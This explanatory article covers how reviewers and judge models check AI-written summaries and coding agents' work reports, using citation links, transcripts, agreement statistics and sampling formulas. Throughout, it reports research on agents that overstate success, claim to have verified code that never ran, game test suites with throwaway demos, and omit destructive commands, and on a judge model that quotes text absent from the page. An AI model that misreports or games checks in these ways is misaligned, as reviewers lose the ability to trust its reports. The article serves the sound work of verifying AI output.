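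These tools are for reviewers who have less and less time for each change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and colleagues found that the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume while its pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its size, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading. Asking a reviewer with this workload to read three hunks first is a small request.

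### Claims that no single hunk supports

Claims (f) and (g) link to real hunks, but reading those hunks isn't enough to check either claim. Whether successful orders work as before depends on the other hunks and on code that the pull request doesn't touch. Whether the shop still loses orders depends on what happens when the database fails.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. After a restart, the user got the same errors, because the routine that created the tables was discarding every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. A link from the agent's claim to the changed lines would have shown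 the new calls, and a reviewer could easily have accepted them as proof.

Claims about a program's behaviour need evidence from running it, such as a test result or a log. Yang and colleagues require the evidence to match the claim's object, conditions and state. For claim (g), this means a log from the code that saves orders (the object), with the database switched off (the conditions), in the version that the agent submitted (the state). A genuine log of successful tests with a working database would not show what happens during an outage.

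Passing tests can also mislead when the agent has worked towards them. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that had access to the test suite while building a software library passed it by copying the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, leaving the library itself unused or missing. A link to the test log would support the claim that the tests pass, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the library works would also need to check that the tests run the library's code.

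### Naming the version

Line 40 of a file may contain different code after the next edit, so a link also has to specify the version of the code. Git, the most common version-control software, gives every saved version (a commit) an identifier computed from its contents. A link that includes the identifier always opens the same code.

The summary can then become outdated, because GitHub doesn't update a Copilot summary when the author adds commits. If a later commit cut the shop's retries from three to one, claim (a) would still give the number as three. A link to the old commit would show code that matches the claim but that the shop is about to replace, while a link to the newest commit would reveal the error but might open on the wrong lines. Devin Review keeps links to older commits unchanged and offers a button for switching to the latest. If the newest commits haven't been analysed,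 a banner shows the last reviewed commit and the number of new ones.

Test logs go out of date in the same way. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the recorded actions. The record contradicted six reports on newly created agents. In four of those, the builder wrote that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version of the code, or of the part in question, had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program for repairing code produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

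Across two kinds of task, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which described the work as complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest checking reports of success first.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 public pull requests from five coding agents. They scored how well each description fitted its code:

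$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code, $s_f$ whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, and $s_t$ whether the wording fits the type of task. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as mismatches.

The true rate is probably higher. When two of the researchers judged 600 descriptions by hand, they found that the formula had caught 55% of the clear mismatches and that 74% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches. Adjusting for both errors gives about 2.4%, but this estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The researchers also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate. The formula doesn't compare individual claims with the code, so it would miss a description that listed three retries where the code made two.

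The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 wholly or partly inaccurate descriptions into types. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the code didn't contain, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or placeholder text. Hunk links address the first two problems, because a change that doesn't exist has no hunk to link to, and a change that the description leaves out appears among the unlinked hunks. Some descriptions may be incomplete because of how agents write them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises agent developers to have agents work from the whole set of changes instead of stringing together notes on individual commits.

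Programmers merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 mismatches, and programmers merged 3.4% of those. Reviewers may have noticed the bad descriptions, but some of the mismatched pull requests were probably unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

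*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that agents' descriptions generally fit their code. It used language models to score how similar descriptions and diffs are in meaning, and with one model the average score was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. But a high score mostly shows that the two texts are about the same thing, so a wrong description can also score high. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and in their hand-checked sample only 8% of its flags were correct.

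The results are worse for the reports that agents write at the end of a piece of work. Yang and colleagues took one report from each of 435 randomly chosen conversations between developers and agents and compared it with the earlier messages and tool records. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or that went beyond what they established. This is more than 20 times the rate that Gong and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted a report if it had even one such claim, and they included claims about tests and results as well as code.

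Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Users object only to errors they notice, so other kinds of error may be more common than this sample suggests.

In small controlled tests, agents rarely report unfinished work as finished. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small programming tasks, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most set-ups never took the shortcut while reporting success, and the worst did so twice, but a one-line task leaves much less to misreport than an afternoon's work on a real program.

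### Links into agent transcripts

An agent's work also leaves a transcript, a sequence of messages, commands and results. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research lab that makes Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts. At the reading speed used earlier, a transcript that long would take a day's work or more to read, so people read summaries. The links in those summaries point to numbered steps in the transcript.

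Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of Docent's documentation, describes how a judge model reads a transcript and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. The developer can require the judge to cite specific passages to support its answer. If the judge reads only the last five messages, those messages keep their original numbers, so a citation still leads to the right place in the full transcript.

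Docent can also have a model group the findings from many transcripts, for example into common types of mistake. In the documentation's example, the grouping model reads one- or two-sentence summaries of the transcripts, so its evidence is text from another model. A reviewer has to go one step further back to reach what the agent did. Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to produce a difference even if no valid one exists. Such a difference could still come with working links.

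Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool for testing how AI models behave. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the environment, and a judge model scores the conversation. The judge extracts quotations from the transcript before writing its summary from them, like the systems described earlier that choose passages first. Anthropic reports that the judge invented far fewer details this way and that highlighting the quotations "dramatically sped up" reading, but both claims are the developers' impressions, without measurements. In the current version, which Meridian Labs maintains with the UK's AI Security Institute, each score has a written justification that cites specific messages. The quality of these links matters in practice because Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

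In Petri, the auditor can rewind a conversation and try something else, which leaves several branches. "Message 14" may exist in each of them, so a link must identify the branch as well as the message.

The method of counting unlinked hunks also works for transcripts if a program lists only the unmentioned steps that change something, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Most steps only read or search, so a list of every unmentioned step would be useless. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* similarly counts runs in which an agent executed a destructive command and never mentioned it.

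### When the step is the agent's own account

Suppose the transcript of the shop's coding agent ends with these steps, and the summary claims that all tests pass.

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| 41 | The agent edits the code that saves orders |
| 42 | The agent runs the tests, and the test program prints "48 passed" |
| 43 | The agent edits the same code again |
| 44 | The agent writes "All tests pass" |

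A link to step 44 proves only that the agent wrote the sentence, though it would satisfy the "According to" test and the claim would count towards citation recall. Step 42 is better evidence because it contains the test program's output, but the agent changed the code afterwards. The transcript doesn't show that the final code passes, and the reviewer would learn this only by reading step 43, which no claim mentions.

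Entries that look like neutral records can also come from the agent. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation of a system that records agents' conversations, describes a field that names the user the agent worked for. The agent supplies the name, "and nothing checks it". Even a genuine record of an action may not establish its result. *AgentSWE* cautions that a completed entry in an agent's action log doesn't show that the agent's workspace ended up in the right state. In Petri, the auditor model usually makes up the tool results. These are suitable for studying how the tested model reacts, but a link to one is not evidence about any real system.

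A record that the agent couldn't write or alter is better evidence. Many software teams have a separate server that runs the tests on each submitted commit and keeps the log. A link to that log resolves both objections to the shop's claim, because the log identifies the version tested and the agent didn't produce the log. For a claim about a file or a database, the equivalent is to inspect it after the agent has finished.

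Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that compares each claim in a report with the transcript. On 419 of their reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The model it uses, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They used their own annotations as the correct answers, so reports annotated by someone else would be a harder test.

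## Judging whether a passage supports its claim

A link may open a sentence, a hunk or a test log, but somebody still has to compare what is there with the claim. The work has five steps:

1. Split each sentence of the summary into claims that can be true or false separately.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself.
3. Open the linked passage and read the text around it.
4. Compare the names, numbers, dates, hedges and scope.
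5. Give the claim a label, such as "supported" or "not supported".

A reviewer checking a single sentence takes most of these steps without noticing. The steps matter more when several people or a program share the work, because they must all divide and label the text in the same way.

### Splitting sentences into claims

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a language model to split the summaries Google shows above its search results into separate claims. Under their instructions, the model splits "The update adds live translation and battery improvements" into two claims but keeps "John Smith said the law would take effect in July 2026" as one, because the source may show only that he said so. If a summary mentions a vote "next month" without giving a date, the model must not supply one.

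In their worked example, a summary about the 2026 NFL draft listed four television channels: ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes. The model extracted claims for the last three but not for ESPN, so a mistake there would have gone unchecked. Two annotators reviewed 100 summaries and found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but that the model had missed 273 facts. A reviewer who works from a list of extracted claims should therefore compare the list with the summary first.

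Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose the relationship between them. If a summary contains the sentence "The shop lost orders because the configuration changed", a reader may confirm that the shop lost orders and that the configuration changed without checking whether the change caused the loss. The causal connection needs to be checked as a separate claim.

Many sentences don't make sense alone. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 sets of test data and had a language model discard statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation". The model discarded about 42% of the examples.

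The reviewer also has to decide which claims a link belongs to. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) use a program to extract claims and links from AI-written research reports. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program assigns it to all the unlinked sentences before it. A stricter rule would treat those sentences as having no link, which would lower citation recall.

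### Comparing the details

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested judge models by planting 19 kinds of error in a long report. People can also use the list of errors as a checklist. Some errors change a name, place, date or number. Others swap cause and effect, inflate a result, mix true and false details, or stretch a specific finding into a general one.

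Scope errors are easy to overlook because every word may look familiar. Line 3 of the outage report gives the share of *requests* that failed, about 3%. The claim "About 3% of customers could not order" uses the same number for a different quantity, since one customer can send many requests.

A value in the claim can also appear in the source but belong to something else. "The outage began at 09:10" is wrong, although 09:10 is in the report as the time of the configuration change. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery instruct their judge model to check that each value belongs to the right thing.

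### Five labels

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used five labels instead of a plain yes or no. The table shows their own examples.

| Label | Meaning | Claim in Google's summary | Content of the cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages support the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same information |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader or less specific terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and a usual length of three and a half hours |
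| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first feature as a director, dates from 2024 | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | No page mentions the claim | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers |

In this scheme, "omitted" describes an unsupported claim, one that is in the summary but not in the sources. It does not refer to information the summary leaves out, such as the eleven lost orders.

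The audit counted clear and vague claims as consistent with the sources and the other three kinds as inconsistent, which is generous to vague claims. One example in the judge model's instructions pairs the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera with a page that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". The claim fails the "According to" test, yet it counts as consistent.

The audit also compared each claim with all the cited pages together. The choice matters a great deal for the outage summary.

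| Claim | Against the linked line | Against the whole report |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The outage lasted 48 minutes | Clear | Clear |
| (b) A configuration change caused it | Vague | Vague |
| (c) About 3% of requests failed | Omitted | Clear |
| (d) The change was rolled back | Omitted | Omitted |
| (e) The review is still under way | No link to judge | Clear |

Four of the five claims are consistent with the source by the audit's method, although the summary's citation recall is only 20%. The method measures whether a summary agrees with its sources as a group, not whether a particular link leads a reader to the evidence.

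Even claim (a) is open to dispute. The audit's human annotators used "clear" only for literal support and "vague" for support that a reader has to infer. Line 1 gives two times, and the reader has to subtract them to get 48 minutes, so a strict annotator would call the support for (a) vague, even though the figure is exact.

### Hard cases

Claim (b) drops the "likely" in line 2, and it fits none of the five labels well. Line 2 discusses the cause and doesn't contradict the claim, and no other line conflicts with it, which leaves only "vague". The claim then counts as consistent, although the summary presents an open question as settled. A reviewer should reject it, as Rashkin and colleagues' standard requires. The author of line 2 would object to the sentence "According to this report, a configuration change caused the outage".

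**The figure may be for the wrong year.** In the Oscars example in the table, the 10:30 ending time is from the 2025 ceremony. The same error is easy to make with source tables. If a claim about 2025 revenue uses a figure from the 2024 column, a link to that cell alone would show a matching number, so the reviewer has to read the column heading too.

Some claims need two passages to support them. "The configuration change came four minutes before the outage" depends on the time of the change in line 2 (09:10) and the time of the outage in line 1 (09:14). Neither line is enough alone, so the reviewer should judge them together. Onweller and colleagues' program scores each link against the claim separately, so a well-supported claim that needs two links can fail twice.

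**Arithmetic.** The same claim needs a subtraction, so the reviewer checks the two times against the source and then checks the subtraction. Researchers disagree on whether calculated claims need a link. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a method for rating citations, exempts sentences that repeat the user's question and conclusions that an answer draws from its own earlier sentences, such as the calorie count of an Oreo without its filling. Its annotators traced 87.0% of the statements in a set of AI answers to the retrieved passages and 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer. The rest came from the question or from the model's own knowledge.

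**A quotation can read differently in context.** Suppose the shop's final review says, "Engineers first thought that a disk had failed. The logs ruled this out." A summary could quote "a disk had failed" and link to it. Court opinions can cause the same problem, because judges often lay out an argument before they reject it.

### How far people agree

Trained people with detailed rules usually agree on whether a passage supports a claim. Three annotators rated each citation for CiteEval on a scale from 1 to 5, after three pilot rounds to improve the guidelines. Their agreement was 0.774 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. The two annotators in the Google audit agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.94, but they worked from references that the judge model had already picked out.

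An agreement score can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, asked three legal analysts whether citations in court opinions and legal briefs supported the statements they followed. All three gave the same answer for nine of ten citations from opinions and eight of ten from briefs. Yet kappa for the briefs was −0.07, which is worse than chance, because the analysts gave one answer so often that they would be expected to agree almost every time by chance. Verma used a different score that avoids this problem, which was 0.85 for the briefs. Ten citations of each kind are too few for a firm estimate with either score.

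Annotators agree much less often on difficult cases. Seo and colleagues picked out 344 examples in which at least one of four judge models contradicted the official label and language models judged the contradicting verdict well reasoned in three further checks. Two annotators then read each example, taking about four minutes on average, and their answers matched in only 52.4% of cases.

After a second look, the researchers put 159 of the 344 down as ambiguous. In 117 cases the official label was wrong, and in 68 the judge model was. They sorted the ambiguous cases by their main cause:

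- **Context (37.7%).** The source is incomplete or indirect. It may give only a surname where the claim has a full name.
- **Language (29.6%).** A word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading.
- **Knowledge (20.1%).** The reader needs a fact that isn't in the source. In one example, a judge model accepted a claim because it took "Red Devils" and "United" to mean the same football club. An annotator who didn't know the nickname might have rejected the claim.
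- **Numbers (10.1%).** It is unclear how much rounding is acceptable, as when the source has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000.

A team can settle many of these disputes in advance by writing rules about, for example, how much rounding it accepts and what its readers may take as common knowledge. Such rules make labels more consistent, but an outsider with different rules may still disagree with the labels.

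### How accurate judge models are

A judge model automatically compares the passage with the claim. Early systems used an entailment classifier, a model that decides whether one text implies another. One widely used version joins the passages cited for a sentence and returns 1 if they imply the sentence and 0 otherwise. Newer systems give a general language model a rubric, a written list of criteria, and usually ask for a reason along with the verdict.

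Xu, Qi and colleagues compared both kinds with human ratings of 1,000 AI answers. For single statements, the entailment classifier's verdicts had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. An existing rubric method with GPT-4o reached 0.61, and the researchers' own method, also based on GPT-4o, reached 0.73. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, because the human ratings also reflected redundant links and weak sources, which it isn't designed to measure. But the classifier is limited by judging each sentence in isolation, so it can't identify what "it" refers to in a sentence like "It establishes the concept of inertia".

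AttributionBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests yes-or-no judgements of whether a source supports a claim. According to Onweller and colleagues, even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached only 80% macro-F1 on it. In Seo and colleagues' tests a year later, OpenAI's o1 reached 88.7% when given nine worked examples in its prompt. MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained for such checks, reached 81.2%. It did about as well as larger models on simpler material but much worse on claims that need several steps of reasoning.

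These scores depend heavily on the quality of the human labels. MiniCheck ranked second among nine models before Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, and fifth afterwards. Every model's score rose by about eight points or more, partly because the researchers inspected only examples where a model had disagreed with the label.

#### Newer models

Leung and colleagues tested eight more recent judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs of claim and link. On factual support, their F1 scores for recognising good citations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the more obvious ones, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their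 claims. All the pairs came from one report, and a panel of six judge models chose the correct answers, which a person then reviewed.

Verma found the opposite fault in legal citations. He took real citations and changed either the case or only the page. Fourteen model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs.

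The two results are compatible. Leung and colleagues mostly changed the facts in the claims, which judges notice. Verma kept the claims and changed the evidence, so the judge read a page that came from the right case, and was often about the same dispute, but didn't support the claim. Claim (c) in the outage summary has that kind of fault.

In one of Verma's examples, a citation for the rule that statements must "be analyzed in context" led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a supporting sentence that was not on the page. In about two thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation also referred to explicit text that didn't exist. A reviewer who reads only GPT-5's explanation would probably believe it.

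Verma then tried a stricter prompt, telling the judges to look for quoted words and to accept a page only if that page itself supported the claim. The table shows four of the fourteen set-ups on court opinions.

| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Good citations rejected | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Good citations rejected, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
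| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Every set-up caught more wrong pages with the stricter prompt but also rejected more good citations. Stronger models released since then may do better, although GPT-6 Astra also made mistakes when Yang and colleagues had it check agents' work reports.

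### What a program can settle

Most of Verma's wrong-page citations came with a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the page. An ordinary text search would have caught these without any legal judgement.

A program can also confirm that a link opens, that the cited line exists and that a link to code points to the right version. Matching becomes less reliable when the same thing can appear in several forms. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether scientific references exist and whether their details are right. Its rules are strict for titles but lenient for authors' names, and allow for papers whose year and venue changed between preprint and publication.

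A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic lookup matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish references that don't exist from those its databases didn't cover.

A program can only partly check numbers. It can list every number in a claim that is missing from the passage, but it would flag the correct 48 minutes in claim (a) and accept the Oscars' ending time from the wrong year. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the passage, not proof that the claim is wrong. Checking for dropped hedges, changes of scope and quotations out of context requires a reader or a judge model with measured error rates.

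### When writer and judge share a weakness

A model that misread "likely cause" as "cause" when it wrote the outage summary may well misread line 2 again when it checks claim (b). Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, warn that a model that checks its own writing can repeat its original bias. They give this as a reason their system uses two judges from different developers and a third developer's model to extract and correct the claims. This is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

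Judges from different companies often reach the same verdicts. In Leung and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 93.6% of decisions. Much of that agreement was probably on correct answers, so the figure doesn't show how many errors the two share. But with agreement that high, a second judge may add little.

A summariser and its judge can also rely on the same faulty evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a newer document has replaced a cited one. With a correct publisher's record of replacements, the judges were nearly as accurate as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than with the documents' texts alone, and they usually didn't mention the conflict between the record and the texts. When a label warned that the record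 was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely returned to their text-only results, including the false alarms. If a summariser and its judge use the same incomplete index, the judge's agreement doesn't independently confirm the summary.

### Calibrating a judge against people

Before relying on a judge model, a team can measure its errors on a sample that people have labelled:

1. Take claims from the material that the judge will work on, including some that it accepted and some that it rejected. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery took 20 claims for each of their five labels, because a random hundred would have contained only one or two ambiguous ones.
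2. Have two people label the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements.
3. Count the bad claims that the judge accepted and the good claims that it rejected separately, since one overall score can hide a judge that is much too strict or too lenient.
4. Weight the results by how common each label is in the full set. In the Google audit, this turned 98 matches out of 100 into an estimated accuracy of 95.6%.

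The two error rates can then correct the judge's count. Let $q$ be the share of claims that the judge rejects, $m$ the share of bad claims that it misses and $f$ the share of good claims that it wrongly rejects. The rejected claims consist of the bad ones it caught and the good ones it got wrong, so if $p$ is the true share of bad claims,

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

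Suppose a judge rejects 20 of 100 claims and has roughly the error rates of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on court opinions, $m = 0.40$ and $f = 0.13$. Then $p = 0.07/0.47$, or about 15%. Of the 15 bad claims, the judge rejected nine and accepted six. The other 11 rejected claims were good. The correction gives a fair estimate for the whole batch, but a person still has to read the 20 rejected claims to find the nine real errors, and the other six errors remain unidentified among the 80 accepted claims.

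The error rates hold only for material like the sample. Verma's judges did better on briefs than on opinions, although both are legal texts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes a system that accepted any reference its lookup had confirmed, with no further review. That step had passed a check on earlier data but failed on the new collection.

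## Choosing how many claims to check, and which

A reviewer without time to check every claim in a long summary may check a few and judge the whole summary by those. Factories have long inspected goods this way. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet, because that would have left none to ship, but some might have failed in battle if it had tested none. Harold Dodge, who helped popularise the method, reasoned that an inspector should draw a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the batch based on the result.

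A reader can treat a summary as a batch of claims, but checking all of them may take too long.

### What a clean spot check is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who picks claims at random and passes the summary only if every one of them has support. The model has four quantities:

- $n$ is the number of claims in the summary.
- $f$ is the number of bad claims, meaning false or unsupported ones, in a summary that has any.
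- $b$ is the number of claims the reviewer checks.
- $p$ is the probability, before any check, that the summary is sound, meaning that it has no bad claims.

A bad summary passes if the reviewer happens to pick only good claims. The chance of this is

$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

The bottom of the fraction counts all the ways to choose $b$ claims from $n$, and the top counts the ways that avoid every bad one. A sound summary always passes, so the probability that a summary is sound, given that it passed, is

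$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Bańka and Chudziak call this the "predictive value of pass".

Suppose a summary has 40 claims, a bad summary of this length would contain two bad claims, and the reviewer thinks it equally likely to be sound or bad ($n = 40$, $f = 2$, $p = 0.5$). The reviewer checks five claims and finds no bad ones. If the summary is bad, the first bad claim has a 35/40 chance of being outside the sample, and the second then has a 34/39 chance, so $q$ is 0.76. The reviewer's confidence that the summary is sound rises from 50% to $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.76)$, or 57%.

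With 20 clean checks, $q$ falls to 0.24 and confidence rises to 0.80. Reaching 0.95 confidence takes 31 checks, more than three quarters of the summary's claims.

Bańka and Chudziak also give a rule for how confident a reviewer should be before accepting a summary. If accepting a sound summary gains $V$ and accepting a bad one loses $L$, the reviewer should accept when confidence is at least $L/(V+L)$. If $L$ is four times $V$, the threshold is 0.80, and the 40-claim summary needs 20 checks.

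The result depends strongly on the starting probability $p$. Five clean checks raise confidence only from 0.90 to 0.92 for a system whose summaries are sound 90% of the time, and 20 clean checks raise it only from 0.20 to 0.51 for one whose summaries are sound 20% of the time. The best source for $p$ is an audit of similar summaries. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of coding agents' work reports, so a reviewer of such reports could start with a $p$ of about 0.63.

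### Padding with true claims

If a system adds true claims to a summary and the reviewer still checks five, each bad claim is less likely to be checked. Bańka and Chudziak tested this on summaries they assembled from labelled claims in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset. Each bad summary had two bad claims, and the simulated reviewer checked five claims.

| Claims in the summary | Share checked | Bad summaries that pass | All summaries that pass | Confidence after a pass |
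|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 61% | 0.82 |
| 80 | 6% | 88% | 94% | 0.53 |

The longer summaries passed more often, but a pass was much weaker evidence that they were accurate, so anyone who judged the system by its pass rate would think it had improved.

The effect is smaller when the number of errors grows with summary length. When the researchers made a fifth of the claims bad in each bad summary, confidence fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 as the summaries grew from 10 to 80 claims. A long summary with only one or two errors is the hardest to judge from a spot check.

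To keep confidence constant, the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the summary. For example, if a summary is equally likely to contain no bad claims or two, reaching 0.80 confidence that it contains none takes 5 clean checks for a summary of 10 claims and 40 for a summary of 80. Bańka and Chudziak recommend that organisations either scale their checking this way or limit the length of what they generate.

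The experiments agree closely with the formulas. This is expected because the simulated reviewer drew claims at random and never misjudged one. The experiments don't test the model on AI-written summaries, where some claims matter more than others and errors may be related.

### What a faster check buys

Suppose that checking a claim takes four minutes without a link, because the reviewer has to search the source, and one minute with a link. Both times are assumed, and one minute is longer than Guan's annotators needed for news. In 20 minutes, the reviewer can check five claims without links or 20 with them. For the 40-claim summary, links therefore raise the confidence from 0.57 to 0.80.

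Without links, reading the whole source may be faster than sampling. The 31 checks needed for 0.95 would take over two hours at four minutes each, while reading a 10,000-word source would take about 42 minutes. With links, the 31 checks would take about half an hour.

### A checker who misses errors

So far, the reviewer has recognised every bad claim in the sample. Suppose instead that the reviewer notices only 70% of the bad claims examined. With five checks of the 40-claim summary, there is a 76% chance that the sample contains no bad claim, a 22% chance that it contains one and a 1% chance that it contains both. The reviewer overlooks a single bad claim 30% of the time and a pair 9% of the time, so

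$$q = 0.763 + 0.3 \times 0.224 + 0.09 \times 0.013 = 0.83$$

The next table compares this reviewer with a perfect one.

| Checks (of 40) | $q$, perfect reviewer | Confidence | $q$, 70% reviewer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 31 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

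With five checks, the two reviewers get almost the same results because most of the bad claims are outside the sample. With 20 or more, the reviewer's attention matters as much as the number of checks. The 70% reviewer can't reach 0.95 even by checking all 40 claims, so past a certain point it's better to check more carefully, or to have a second person check, than to check more claims.

A rate of 70% is not pessimistic for some kinds of error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessing AI answers to questions about research papers rarely noticed wrong citation details. One noticed an error only because it was in the expert's own name. When given a list of error types to look for, five experts found such errors.

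### A typical AI Overview

The model also fits the short summaries that Google shows above its search results. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the average summary had 13 claims, 42% of summaries had no inconsistent claims, and the rest averaged about 2.5. With $n = 13$, $f = 2$ and $p = 0.42$, three clean checks give $q = 0.58$ and a confidence of 0.56. If a bad summary has three bad claims instead of two, confidence is 0.63. Most readers in Ding and colleagues' study made fewer than three checks. A confidence of 0.95 would take about ten checks, so the reader might as well check all 13.

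These inputs depend on how the auditors defined support. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the cited pages together and found 95% of claims in health summaries consistent. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared each statement in Google's medical summaries with the text it cited directly, and estimated that only 57% were supported. By that stricter standard, three random checks would find at least one unsupported statement about four times in five, and hardly any summary would be fully supported. A reviewer should therefore take $p$ and $f$ from an audit that used the reviewer's own definition of support.

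### One summary or the whole system

NIST notes that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether to accept a batch, not for estimating its quality. The same distinction applies to summaries. A reader wants to decide whether to rely on a particular summary, while a company choosing a summarising system wants to estimate how often the system's claims are wrong.

When a spot-check finds no errors, a simple rule from medical research can estimate how high the system's error rate might still be. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule for side effects. If no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients. The rule is meant for samples larger than 30, but at exactly 30 it gives 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%. So if 30 claims drawn at random from a system's summaries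 all have support, the system's error rate is probably below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 randomly drawn claims, all supported.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who finds no events should ask how thorough the search was. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a parasitic disease, includes the test's accuracy in the calculation. Doing the same for the reviewer who notices 70% of errors and raises no false alarms raises the upper limit on the error rate, after 30 checks that find no errors, from 10% to about 14%.

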